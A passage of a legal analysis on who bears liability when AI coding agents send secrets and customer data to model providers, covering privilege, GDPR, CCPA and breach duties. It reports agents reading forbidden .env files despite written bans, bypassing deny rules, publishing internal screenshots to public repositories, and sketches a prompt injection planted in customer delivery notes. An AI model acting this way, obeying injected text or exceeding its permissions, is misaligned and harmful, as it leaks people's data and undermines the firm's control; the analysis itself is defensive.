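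- **Assini v. Hayward** (New York state court, 4 June). The judge quashed a subpoena that demanded a defendant's entire account from OpenAI.

These courts reasoned that typing material into ChatGPT does not waive work product protection, because a party waives it only by giving the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it.

The cases conflict less than they seem to. In Heppner, Rakoff held that the documents never qualified for work product protection, although Foley & Lardner describe the case as holding that sharing with an AI tool waives it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that the cases mostly differ in their facts, and that courts should treat confidentiality and waiver as separate questions.

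| Protection | What ends it | Consumer account | Business contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-client privilege | Disclosure to most outsiders | Denied in Heppner | Stronger claim, since the provider owes confidentiality |
| Work product | Disclosure to an opponent, or making it much likelier | Upheld in four civil cases; denied in Heppner on other grounds | At least as strong |
| Trade secret | Disclosure to someone with no duty of confidence | Denied in Trinidad | Probably survives |

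An article in the National Law Review argues that Heppner applies directly to trade secrets, because a firm that puts them into a public AI tool risks a finding that it disclosed them voluntarily. One part of Heppner's reasoning does carry over. Rakoff asked what the provider was allowed to do with the text, and a court has to ask the same question to decide whether the provider owed a duty of confidence.

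But his remark about waiver, that telling Claude was like telling any other third party, doesn't apply to trade secrets. Trade secret owners routinely share secrets with suppliers and contractors, and keep their protection as long as the recipients have a duty of confidence. The four civil rulings don't fit trade secrets well either. It doesn't help the owner that the provider isn't an opponent, because disclosure to anyone without a duty of confidence is enough to end the protection.

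### Promises to clients and to courts

A firm often holds other people's secrets under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the payment test belongs to a client, and the firm has promised to show the client's code only to staff and subcontractors who need it and accept the same duty of confidence. A model provider that has a business contract with the firm might count as such a subcontractor, depending on the wording, but one the developer reached through her personal subscription almost certainly wouldn't.

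American courts have recently interpreted very similar promises. A court's protective order limits what the parties to a lawsuit may do with each other's confidential documents. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December in *Airbnb v. Tillman* that closely resembles the payment test. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his hard drive and let Codex work there. The order required anyone who intended to submit such files to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards in writing first. Tillman had not done so, and argued that he didn't need to because he had never uploaded anything.

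The magistrate judge held that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case. Either side could still file objections with the district judge.

Tillman's argument was wrong about the technology as well as the wording, because Codex sends OpenAI the contents of any file it reads. He also conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. The ruling could therefore be read narrowly, to require that the agent open a file, or broadly, so that access to the folder is enough. On the broad reading, a firm would break its promise to a client as soon as it started an agent in the client's folder.

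Tillman's account was at least at the Business level, but that wasn't enough, because the order required a certificate. He also told Airbnb that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Many confidentiality agreements require the recipient to destroy all copies at the end of a project, and a firm whose AI agents have read a client's files has the same problem. It can delete its own copies and show the client the provider's retention terms, but it can't inspect the provider's servers.

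Courts have written several kinds of rules on AI use that clients might copy. According to Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language*, a Minnesota federal court in July 2025 banned the parties in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* from giving confidential data to any generative AI platform. Sending the data would break such a rule even if the provider retained none of it. In chemical injury litigation in Kansas, a magistrate judge required parties to give written notice before using an AI tool on the other side's documents, partly because submitting them to an open tool might violate American privacy laws and the GDPR (Law360's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026)).

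The order in *Morgan* is the most useful model for a commercial contract. It allows confidential information into an AI tool only if the contract bars the provider from storing or using inputs for training, bars it from disclosing them unless that is essential to the service, and requires it to delete them at the customer's request. Any third party that receives the inputs must accept equally strict duties, and the user must keep written proof of these protections. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that these terms rule out most cheap AI tools. They would also rule out a reseller that forwards requests to an open marketplace.

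A firm that breaks a client's confidentiality agreement may owe the client far more than it can recover from the provider. If the agreement has no liability cap and the client loses $300,000 because a thief copied its code from the provider, the firm could owe the client the full amount. With a $24,000 cap in its Anthropic or OpenAI contract, the firm would have to pay at least $276,000 itself. In the EU, the client could also bring a trade secret claim, because the directive treats disclosure in breach of a confidentiality agreement as unlawful even if it was unintentional.

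### Personal data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the 500 customers' protection depends on where they live and what the records contain. The best-known state law, California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), applies to businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million, and to smaller ones that handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. A small firm with a few thousand customers may have no duties under it.

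The CCPA classifies recipients mainly by contract. A *service provider* processes personal information on behalf of a business, under a written contract that forbids it to sell the information or use it for unrelated purposes. A *contractor* is someone to whom the business makes the information available for a business purpose, under similar restrictions that the contractor certifies it understands. Nearly everyone else is a *third party*. A provider without the required contract can't be a service provider under the CCPA, whereas under the GDPR a provider that works only on the firm's instructions is a processor even without a signed contract.

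The developer's choice of account matters here too. The model provider in the payment test is a service provider under a suitable business contract, but a third party under her personal subscription. In that case, if the firm got something of value in return for the data, such as free use of a model, the disclosure could count as a sale. Customers have a right to opt out of sales, but the firm could hardly have offered them that choice for a transfer it didn't know about.

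California gives a provider more freedom than the EU does to use personal information for its own purposes. Its regulations let a service provider use this information internally to improve the services it provides to the business. That could cover some of the software testing for which Together AI kept prompts, and a provider might argue that it also covers training, unless its contract rules that out.

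California's CCPA is stricter about logins than the GDPR. It treats an account login together with its password as *sensitive* personal information, alongside health data and precise location, while the GDPR's special categories don't include passwords. The CCPA also protects employees, so a named developer's login in the .env file would be sensitive information in California, but the law wouldn't cover the shared database password.

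Whether an AI company is a third party also matters under wiretapping laws. In a case against Otter.AI, which transcribes meetings, the plaintiffs allege that the company recorded conversations without everyone's consent and trained its models on the recordings. Otter argued that it can't be a third party because it only does what its customers ask. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note-Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*, the court allowed several claims to proceed, including those under the federal and California wiretapping laws. People whose emails an agent had read might try the plaintiffs' argument, though it is weaker for stored messages than for a live conversation.

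The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets separate federal rules for health records. A clinic or insurer must sign a *business associate agreement* with any company that handles patients' records for it, and that company then has direct legal duties. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's file to a model provider that hasn't signed one, the clinic has made an unlawful disclosure, even if nobody at the provider reads the file. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both forbid customers to send such records without the agreement, so a clinic using either one would also break its contract.

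HIPAA applies to health plans, most care providers and the companies that work for them, but not to private individuals, so it wouldn't protect the message about a broken foot that the developer's agent read in her own mailbox.

The FTC can fill part of this gap by enforcing the ban on deceptive business practices against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts and then kept them. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. If an AI company trained on customers' text after promising not to, the FTC could seek the same remedy, which would be far more expensive for a large language model.

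The ban on deception isn't limited to personal data. If a host advertised zero retention but stored prompts, as the Dragos canaries suggest some did, the broken promise would cover the payment key and source code as well as the customer records. But only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so a firm that lost its code this way would have to sue under its contract or state law.

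## Who must report the disclosure, and who pays for it?

A firm can't sue over a leak or replace a stolen key until it learns of the leak. Under the GDPR, the provider has to tell the firm about a leak, and the firm has to tell the regulator and sometimes its customers. Usually nobody has to report anything when an agent sends customers' records to a provider under a proper contract. The firm may have to report it when records go somewhere it hadn't authorised, but it is often the last to find out. Customers can claim compensation from the firm even if the provider shares the blame, and the firm then has to recover the provider's share.

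### Is it a personal data breach?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Breaking another data protection rule isn't enough. In the payment test, the agent sent 500 records that weren't needed to fix the fault, which probably infringes the rule on data minimisation. But it sent them over an encrypted connection to a company the firm had hired, so there was arguably no breach of security.

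If the firm had barred the agent from the folder with the export, the disclosure was unauthorised and probably a breach, but the firm still might not have to report it. The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification let a controller consider whether it can trust a mistaken recipient, such as a regular supplier, to delete the data and not misuse them. A provider that has promised not to train on the records and to delete them within 30 days fits that description fairly well.

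A controller has to document every breach. Under Article 33, it also has to notify the regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it has to tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is likely to be high. A processor has to tell the controller about any breach without undue delay, whatever the risk.

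| Case | Is it a breach? | Who must notify whom under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Model traffic to a contracted processor | Usually not | Nobody |
| Background upload beyond the firm's instructions | Yes, if it includes personal data | The maker tells the firm; the firm tells the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely |
| Work data sent from a consumer account | Yes, if the firm had forbidden it | The firm tells the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely, and the customers if the risk is high |
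| Later leak at the provider | Yes | The provider tells the firm, which has the same duties as above; the provider tells the regulator about any copy it controls itself |

The maker's duty in the second case is weak in practice, because a company that uploads a whole project on purpose doesn't regard its own design as a breach. A customer of xAI would have learned of Grok Build's uploads from cereblab's analysis. The EDPB allows a controller to investigate briefly after an outside report, and the 72 hours start once the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred.

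In the fourth case, the thief might instead steal messages from a mailbox that someone had connected to an agent for personal use. If the provider is only a processor, it must tell the controller, but the household exemption may mean there is no controller to notify the regulator or the friends who wrote the messages.

None of these duties covers the payment key, although payment companies' terms commonly require a merchant to report a compromised key. If a stranger used the database password, the breach could extend to every customer in the database, so the firm has to check the database's access records before it can say that only 500 people are affected.

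### Two American states

American breach laws cover far fewer types of data. California and New York both require notice for a name combined with, for example, a Social Security number, and for an email address combined with the password to an online account. If the customer export held only names and home addresses, neither state's law would require notice, even if a thief published the data.

Suppose it also held the customers' passwords. California would then require the business to notify them if an unauthorised person acquired the data, or if the business reasonably believed one had. Since January 2026, the business has had 30 days from discovery to do so. If it notifies more than 500 Californians, it must also send the attorney general a copy of the notice. A company that holds data for someone else must tell the owner immediately.

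California does not count it as a breach when an employee or agent of the business (a person or company acting for it, not software) acquires the data in good faith for the business's purposes. That probably covers a model provider under contract with the business, but a provider the developer used through her personal subscription is harder to describe as the business's agent.

New York's law covers unauthorised access as well as acquisition, and also sets a 30-day limit for notification. A business need not notify people if someone authorised to use their data disclosed it inadvertently and the business reasonably concludes that misuse is unlikely. It must record that conclusion in writing and keep the record for five years. This exception comes close to describing the developer and her agent, though the legislature was presumably thinking of misdirected emails.

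### The proposal to change the European rule

The European Commission proposed a looser GDPR reporting rule on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend other digital laws. The AI Act amendment in force since July 2026 is a separate law. Under the proposal, a controller would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

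The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the proposed 96-hour deadline (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026) but rejected the Commission's single EU portal for reporting incidents in favour of one entry point in each country (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The 72-hour rule applies for now, and negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. In late November a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

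The higher threshold matters more than the extra day. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the longer deadline to make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports are necessarily vague. The higher threshold would remove some reports. If the payment test's export had gone to a consumer account, the firm would probably have to report the disclosure of names and addresses under today's rules but might not under the proposal. The Dutch regulator learned from such reports that employees were putting patients' and customers' data into chatbots. With fewer reports, regulators would find it harder to notice the same pattern with agents.

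A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the duty to document every breach, so the firm's files would still contain the evidence. The draft would also require processors to build data protection into the design of their services and, by default, to process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. If this requirement survives the negotiations, a processor that uploads whole projects by default would break a duty of its own, even if its customer's instructions were unclear.

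The EDPB (2026) has adopted a common template for breach notices. National regulators don't have to use it, though DLA Piper (2026) expects most will.

### Why the firm may not know

The 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of a breach, so a firm that never finds out doesn't have to report it. In the payment test, the developer sees a passing result. If the software kept a record of what the agent read, it is in a session file on her laptop, and most firms don't collect these files.

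A log detailed enough to show that the agent opened the customer export may itself contain the export. The AEPD notes that agents' logs can hold data on people who should never have been part of the processing, and that outside services may keep personal data in their own logs. A firm can avoid most of this by logging the name of each file, the time the agent opened it and a fingerprint of its contents, but not the text itself.

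Such a record matters most when the provider keeps nothing. If an attacker copies requests as they pass through a provider that has promised zero retention, the provider can tell the firm when its traffic was exposed but not what it contained. Article 33 requires the firm to give, where possible, the kinds of data and the approximate number of people affected, and only the firm's own records can supply those details.

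A firm can be penalised for reporting a breach late even when its provider was slow to tell it. In 2020 Ireland's regulator fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000, partly for reporting a bug late. Its American parent, acting as its processor, had recognised the possible breach by 3 January 2019 but did not tell the Irish company's data protection officer until 7 January. The Irish company notified the regulator the next day, but the regulator held that it should have known on 3 January. Because the processor was its parent, the case is weaker authority against a small firm that can't control its provider. The EDPB's general position is that a controller becomes aware of a breach when its processor tells it. A Together AI customer that sent personal data in June could therefore count its 72 hours from the arrival of Together AI's notice in November.

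The firm also can't check from outside whether an intruder, as at Together AI, or a maker, as xAI promised, has deleted the data. Article 28 gives a controller the right to audit its processor, but a large provider will normally offer an auditor's report instead of access to its servers. A report on general controls can't confirm that the provider erased a particular request. The firm's breach notice should therefore say that the provider reports having deleted the records, not that the records are gone.

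### Revoking a key

Revoking a key makes the system it opens stop accepting it. The payment company can revoke the payment key, normally when the firm requests it in its account settings, and the firm can change the database password itself. The model provider can delete its copy of .env and warn the firm, but it has no authority to revoke the key or change the password.

The firm should revoke the payment key before arguing with the provider about deletion. Revoking the key makes every copy useless, including any that nobody knows about, whereas deleting the provider's copy does not stop an intruder who has already copied the key.

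The firm has to do this in the right order, or its own payments will stop:

1. It creates a new key and gives it to every program that uses the old one, without putting it in a file the agent can read.
2. It revokes the old key. If someone is already misusing it, the firm should do this first and accept the interruption.
3. It checks what the old key did between the agent's first request that contained it and the revocation.
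4. It looks for anything an intruder could have created with the key, such as new users or further keys, which may keep working after the revocation.

The fourth step is easy to forget, but some of the thieves in the Dragos experiment tried to create new users so that they could return.

Quick revocation can also reduce the firm's duty to notify. Under Article 34, a controller need not tell the people concerned if it has since taken measures that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If the firm changes the database password and its access records show that no unauthorised person used it, it has a good argument for not writing to every customer in the database. That argument doesn't cover the 500 customers whose records the agent sent. For them, deletion is the best remedy left, though it is hard to verify.

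### What customers can claim

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement, including non-material damage such as distress, can claim compensation from the controller or processor. A controller is liable for damage caused by processing that infringes the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke duties that the law places on processors, such as keeping data secure, or acted outside the controller's instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

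The CJEU made that defence difficult in Case C-340/21 (2023). Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency, and data on more than six million people appeared on the internet. One of them sued for the equivalent of about €510 because she feared that somebody would misuse her data. The CJEU held that:

- A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, and a court has to examine the actual measures.
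- The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate.
- The controller isn't excused merely because a criminal caused the disclosure.
- A well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, even if no misuse has happened.

In Case C-741/21, the CJEU held that a firm can't avoid liability just by claiming that an employee ignored instructions. The ruling also helps the firm in one respect, because the criteria for setting fines, such as how serious an infringement was, don't apply to compensation, which only makes good the loss. A customer has to show damage as well as an infringement.

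For ordinary model traffic, the firm's best defence may be that the customer suffered no damage. In Case C-687/21 (2024), an employee of a German electronics shop mistakenly gave a customer's contract, with his income and bank details, to another customer. The shop got it back within half an hour, and there was no sign that the other customer had read it. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. A customer whose record spent 30 days in a provider's log, unread and then deleted, seems to be in the same position. If a thief took the log, her case would be much closer to the Bulgarian one.

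Small awards to each person can add up. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can be damage in itself, and suggested about €100 for people whose Facebook details strangers had collected in bulk. At that rate, the 500 customers could claim €50,000 in total. In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because a European Commission website had sent his internet address to Meta in the United States without the required safeguards. That case is closer to one in which a firm's agent sends records to an American provider without a valid basis for the transfer. At €400 each, the total would be €200,000. Courts in other countries may award less, and many customers would never sue.

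In California, the figures can be higher if the CCPA covers the firm. If poor security led to the theft of the kinds of data the law lists, and the firm fails to remedy the problem within 30 days of written notice, each customer can claim between $107 and $799 without proving any loss. For 500 customers, that is between $53,500 and $399,500. Customers could again claim nothing for an export of only names and addresses.

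### Who bears the loss in the end

When a controller and a processor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82 makes each liable to the customer for all of it. Whoever pays can then recover the other's share.

Suppose a thief exploits poor security at the provider and takes the customer export, and a court awards each of the 500 customers €100. The firm is also at fault, because it left real records where the agent could open them for a test. The customers can collect the whole €50,000 from the firm, which is easier to find and sue. If the court attributes 80% of the responsibility to the provider, the firm can claim back €40,000. It isn't settled how far the liability cap and indemnity in the firm's contract with the provider can reduce that claim. If the provider did nothing wrong and only received the records, the firm pays the full amount.

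The firm will rarely recover anything from the developer. Under Dutch law, for example, an employee doesn't have to compensate her employer for damage she causes at work unless she acted intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. An unwise one-sentence request to an agent doesn't meet that standard.

A regulator can fine the controller, the processor or both, each for its own infringement, and Article 82 gives neither a right to recover its fine from the other. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for security failures, late notices and missing processor contracts. It rises to €20 million or 4% for breaking the basic principles, including data minimisation, and for unlawful transfers abroad. The regulator considers how many people were affected, what precautions the organisation had taken, and whether it reported the infringement itself.

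A French case is the closest precedent for an upload that goes beyond instructions. In 2022 the regulator CNIL fined Dedalus Biologie, which supplied software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million as a processor after a leak of data on almost 500,000 people. Among other failures, Dedalus had extracted more data than two laboratories had asked for when they hired it to move them to another program. An agent's maker does something similar if it copies a whole project when asked for a single answer.

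### Product liability

If an agent discloses a secret because of a fault in its software, its user might think of suing the maker over a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude its liability by contract. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

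The obstacle is the directive's definition of damage, which covers death and injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the "destruction or corruption" of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover disclosure. Under the preamble, privacy infringements and purely economic losses do not by themselves trigger liability. Only individuals can claim, so the firm in the payment test cannot recover its stolen $180,000. The 500 customers are individuals, but they cannot claim for the mere exposure of their addresses.

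A disclosure can still lead to damage that does count. Suppose an agent with a defective filter sends a private user's cloud storage password to a provider, and a thief steals it from the provider and deletes her family photographs. The directive covers this destruction of data, and the thief's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed. The user would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, which would be difficult if the software had behaved exactly as its documentation described. The directive wouldn't apply to developers who supplied the program as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity.

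A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped with some of these cases. It covered fault-based claims and would have had courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system to produce a harmful output or fail to produce an output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. National negligence law still applies, but claimants have to prove the causal link under their own country's rules.

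### Which precautions help in a defence

After C-340/21, a firm that loses customers' data has to prove that its security was appropriate. The GDPR judges this by the risk, the state of the art and the cost, so a cheap and well-known precaution that the firm didn't take will count against it. The four most relevant precautions protect different parts of the payment test:

| Precaution | Payment key | Database password | 500 customer records |
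|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, narrow keys | Sent, but soon worthless | The same, if the database supports temporary logins | Sent |
| Keys added by a gateway | Not sent | Not sent, if the gateway handles database logins | Sent |
| Redaction before sending | Usually caught | Often missed | Mostly missed |
| Blocked files | Not sent, if the block holds | Not sent, if the block holds | Not sent, if the firm also blocks the export |

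**Short-lived, narrow keys** limit the harm after a disclosure. If a provider keeps logs for 30 days, a key that expires after an hour works for only 1/720 of that time. It would have been worthless to an intruder who searched stored prompts weeks later, though not necessarily to one who copied live traffic and tried keys at once. If the key is also narrow, for example limited to a payment company's test system, even a quick thief can't use it to take the firm's money. This is probably the firm's best financial protection, because it still works when other protections have failed.

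**A gateway** keeps the key away from the agent, so the agent can't send it to anyone. In NVIDIA's software for running agents, described in its *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API* (2026), the agent runs in a sandbox and sends its requests to a local address. A program outside the sandbox adds the real key and forwards each request. NVIDIA describes this for the key used to pay for the model, and the firm would need the same arrangement for its payment key. A gateway also records each use of the key, which helps the firm show what happened. But the agent can still ask the gateway to make a harmful payment, so the key's permissions should be narrow as well.

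**Redaction** replaces secrets with placeholders before the text leaves the machine. It often misses passwords that look like ordinary words, as well as names and addresses, which also appear in harmless code. If the filter misses a password when the agent first reads .env, it will probably miss it in every later request. A firm can reasonably present redaction as a second layer of protection, but a court might ask why it relied on a filter to protect customer records when it could have used invented ones.

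Blocking the agent's access to files covers all three kinds of secret and takes little effort. Its value as evidence depends on how the block is enforced. An instruction to stay out of a folder relies on the model to comply, while a restriction in the operating system makes the attempt fail. Agents have sometimes read files that their settings prohibited, so a regulator could fairly ask whether the firm ever tested its block.

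The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat. A firm whose only precaution is a policy that developers must check what their agents read would struggle to show a court that it had taken enough care, especially since that material goes to the provider before the developer can review it.

A firm should keep dated records of its settings and tests, because it may have to prove years later what they were at a particular time. It can also put a canary credential, a fake key that sets off an alarm when someone tries to use it, next to the real key in .env, as Dragos did. If the alarm goes off, whatever else was in the same conversation has probably leaked too. The 72-hour reporting period may then start sooner, but the firm can revoke the real key before the thief uses it.

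## Does it matter that the agent chose to send the data?

When a firm loses customers' records through an agent, it can often truthfully say that nobody decided to send them. In the payment test, the model, not a person, picked the files. Data protection regulators give this almost no weight. The Spanish authority treats an agent as a means of processing, and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the agent's autonomy therefore doesn't change who is responsible. The Dutch authority stressed in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for agents with broad access to their systems.

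So a firm can't blame its software. But several companies influence what the software does, and dividing responsibility among them is harder when the agent does something far from what its user asked for.

### A file nobody mentioned

The payment test is an easy case. The developer asked for a result and left the method to the agent. The test loads .env, so anyone could have predicted with a little thought that the agent would open it. The firm also decided what was in the folder.

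An agent's behavior is harder to predict when something it needs is missing. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the PC and leaked live passwords. Programs often take their settings from these variables, so blocking only the agent's access to .env would not have prevented the leak.

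Udinmwen also reports a leak of production passwords and HR tokens after an assistant read entire configuration files in ten sessions. An employer might fairly be surprised by the first session, but hardly by the tenth, at least if it kept records that would have revealed the pattern. The assistant's own account confirmed the leak, but this is weak evidence because a model can describe its own actions incorrectly. A session log would be stronger evidence.

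### A file the agent was told to leave alone

In April 2026 a programmer using Claude in the code editor Cursor found that Claude had read his .env file and sent the contents to the provider's servers. He had specifically forbidden this in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. One person's experience shows that agents can ignore such instructions, but not how often they do.

Nothing on the computer enforces an instruction in AGENTS.md. Claude Code's "deny rules" block access to chosen files, but an agent might bypass one by writing a short script that opens the file. Operating system permissions are harder to bypass, though they can also stop the firm's own program from reading its settings. One of the programmer's colleagues chose a password manager that supplies .env only after he touches a hardware key. He could still approve a request from the program he is testing without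 realizing that an agent started the program and will read its output.

The written ban does little to protect the firm from its customers' claims. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked and damaged a rival's bus despite written orders not to obstruct other buses. The English court held his employer liable because he was doing his job, though badly, for the employer's benefit. An agent that opens a forbidden file to repair the payment test is in much the same position. The CJEU similarly held, in data protection law, that a controller can't escape liability by pointing to an employee who ignored instructions.

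### Who asked for the file?

A written ban might be more useful against the provider. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. Here, the call for the customer export came from the provider's own server, so the provider's system helped determine what data the provider received. Only a controller may decide which data to process, because that choice is one of the essential means of processing.

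The provider could answer that the firm instructed it to repair the test, and that requesting a file is a step in doing so. A payroll company doesn't become a controller by asking an employer for a missing bank account number. The command also runs on the firm's own machine, and the firm can configure the software to refuse it.

The payroll comparison is weak on this last point, because a clerk reads the payroll company's request and can refuse it, whereas agent software normally answers within a second or so without anyone reading the request. If the provider also makes the agent software, its model requests the file and its program sends it. The customer's only contribution may be default settings that nobody at the firm has looked at. The provider also trained the model, so it influenced how readily the model opens extra files.

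A sensible compromise would be to treat the firm's task as an instruction to process whatever the task reasonably requires. That would cover the customer export, which the payment test uses, even though a handful of records would have been enough, but not a folder of staff appraisals. Reading the appraisals wouldn't automatically make the provider a controller, because Article 28(10) applies only when a processor determines the purposes as well as the means, and the purpose would still be the firm's repair.

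The provider could still be liable. Article 82 makes a processor liable for damage if it acted "outside or contrary to lawful instructions" of the controller. Suppose the firm wrote "do not open the customer export" in AGENTS.md, and the model requested the file anyway. The agent software sends those instructions to the provider along with the developer's request, so the provider could hardly deny having received them.

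It would probably reply that the contract defines what counts as an instruction. OpenAI's data processing agreement, for example, recognises the settings a customer chooses in its tools as instructions, and a sentence in a project's notes isn't a setting. The firm's argument would be stronger if it had used the maker's deny rule and the agent had got round it, because the maker offers that rule for this purpose. No court seems to have decided the point. The argument also works only for personal data, so it would not help the firm recover what a thief took with its payment key.

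### A service nobody chose

An agent can also send data to a recipient that nobody at the firm had considered. The best-documented example is the 13,000 internal screenshots that agents posted to public GitHub projects, which the security company Glow reported in its study *PixelLeak* on 29 September 2026.

Each case that Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to prove that a visual change worked, so that colleagues could compare the screen before and after. On GitHub, colleagues discuss a proposed change on a page called a pull request. A person can add a picture to that page in a web browser, but coding agents work from the command line. Until 1 September, GitHub's command-line tool could add only text, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). Pictures stored in the private project appeared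 broken to reviewers, so the agents put the screenshots in a separate public repository (a project store that anyone can read) and linked to them.

Glow found the images in more than 900 repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations. The average was about 43 images per organisation, but one software company accounted for more than a thousand. Agents working for several of its engineers began posting screenshots publicly in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, and were using it on every task. The agents also posted written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

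At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published a utility company's billing records while checking a fix to an internal screen. At a financial services firm, the published images included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a tool that publishes screenshots by default. In several large organisations, the agent found the tool on its own.

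Glow repeated the task in its lab, asking Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and show the result. The agent had to let reviewers see the images, but could add nothing to the project except one web page. In its recorded reasoning, it concluded that the only way to meet both conditions was to keep the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". It explained why reviewers couldn't see images from a private project, but didn't address whether strangers should see them.

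The lab test involved one agent and one model, though Glow told The Hacker News that the agents in the real cases used several AI models, which it has not named. Glow sells software that controls what agents can do, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded any. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) reports that The Hacker News independently found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot. The behaviour is therefore well established, but the total of 13,000 comes only from Glow.

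Heaton points out that the agents had permission to create repositories and broke no rule they had been given. Under the regulators' approach, each firm is responsible, because it wanted the screenshots and its developer started the agent. That seems right as far as the firm's customers are concerned. But in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where the firm's security team wouldn't normally look and the firm can't delete anything. A firm might have to ask a former employee to remove its customers' billing records from her personal account.

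The Spanish authority expects controllers to adjust their contracts, especially where agents choose their own tools, but a firm can't assess a recipient that doesn't exist until the agent creates it. In practice, the firm can only withhold the agent's permission to create one. Heaton recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything, and enforcing this through the agent's permissions and GitHub's settings rather than by asking in the prompt.

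### When the agent accepts the terms

Some services require users to accept their terms before uploading data. Suppose the payment test sends receipts by email, and the agent signs up to a free email-testing service with the developer's work address. It ticks "I agree", uploads the 500 records and finishes the repair. The terms allow the service to keep uploaded data and use it to improve its products.

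American law would probably recognise a contract here. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed its actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act is slightly stricter, because the electronic agent's action must be legally attributable to the person being bound. The service would argue that the action is attributable to the firm, because the developer ran the agent and the sign-up used the firm's email address. The firm could reply that the developer had no authority to sign contracts for it, so she couldn't give that authority to software.

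The firm might lose whether or not there is a contract. If there is one, the firm has agreed to let an unknown company reuse its customers' records. If there isn't, it has disclosed the records to a company that has no contractual obligations to it. Even if the agent accepted good data protection terms, that would not be enough under the GDPR, because Article 28 requires the controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The firm could not have judged those guarantees, because nobody there knew the service existed.

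The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A service that noticed a program creating an account and uploading hundreds of home addresses might have reason to suspect that nobody intended it. The model law has no force until a country adopts it. It also deals with contracts, so even if a court released the firm from the service's terms, the service would still have the records.

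### Text written by an attacker

Somebody who wants to steal the data can also influence the agent's next step by writing text that the agent reads. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a model receives the user's request and the contents of files as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. In the payment test, any of the 500 customers could have used the delivery notes on an order to tell AI systems to send the settings file to a certain address, and the agent would have read this along with the rest of the export.

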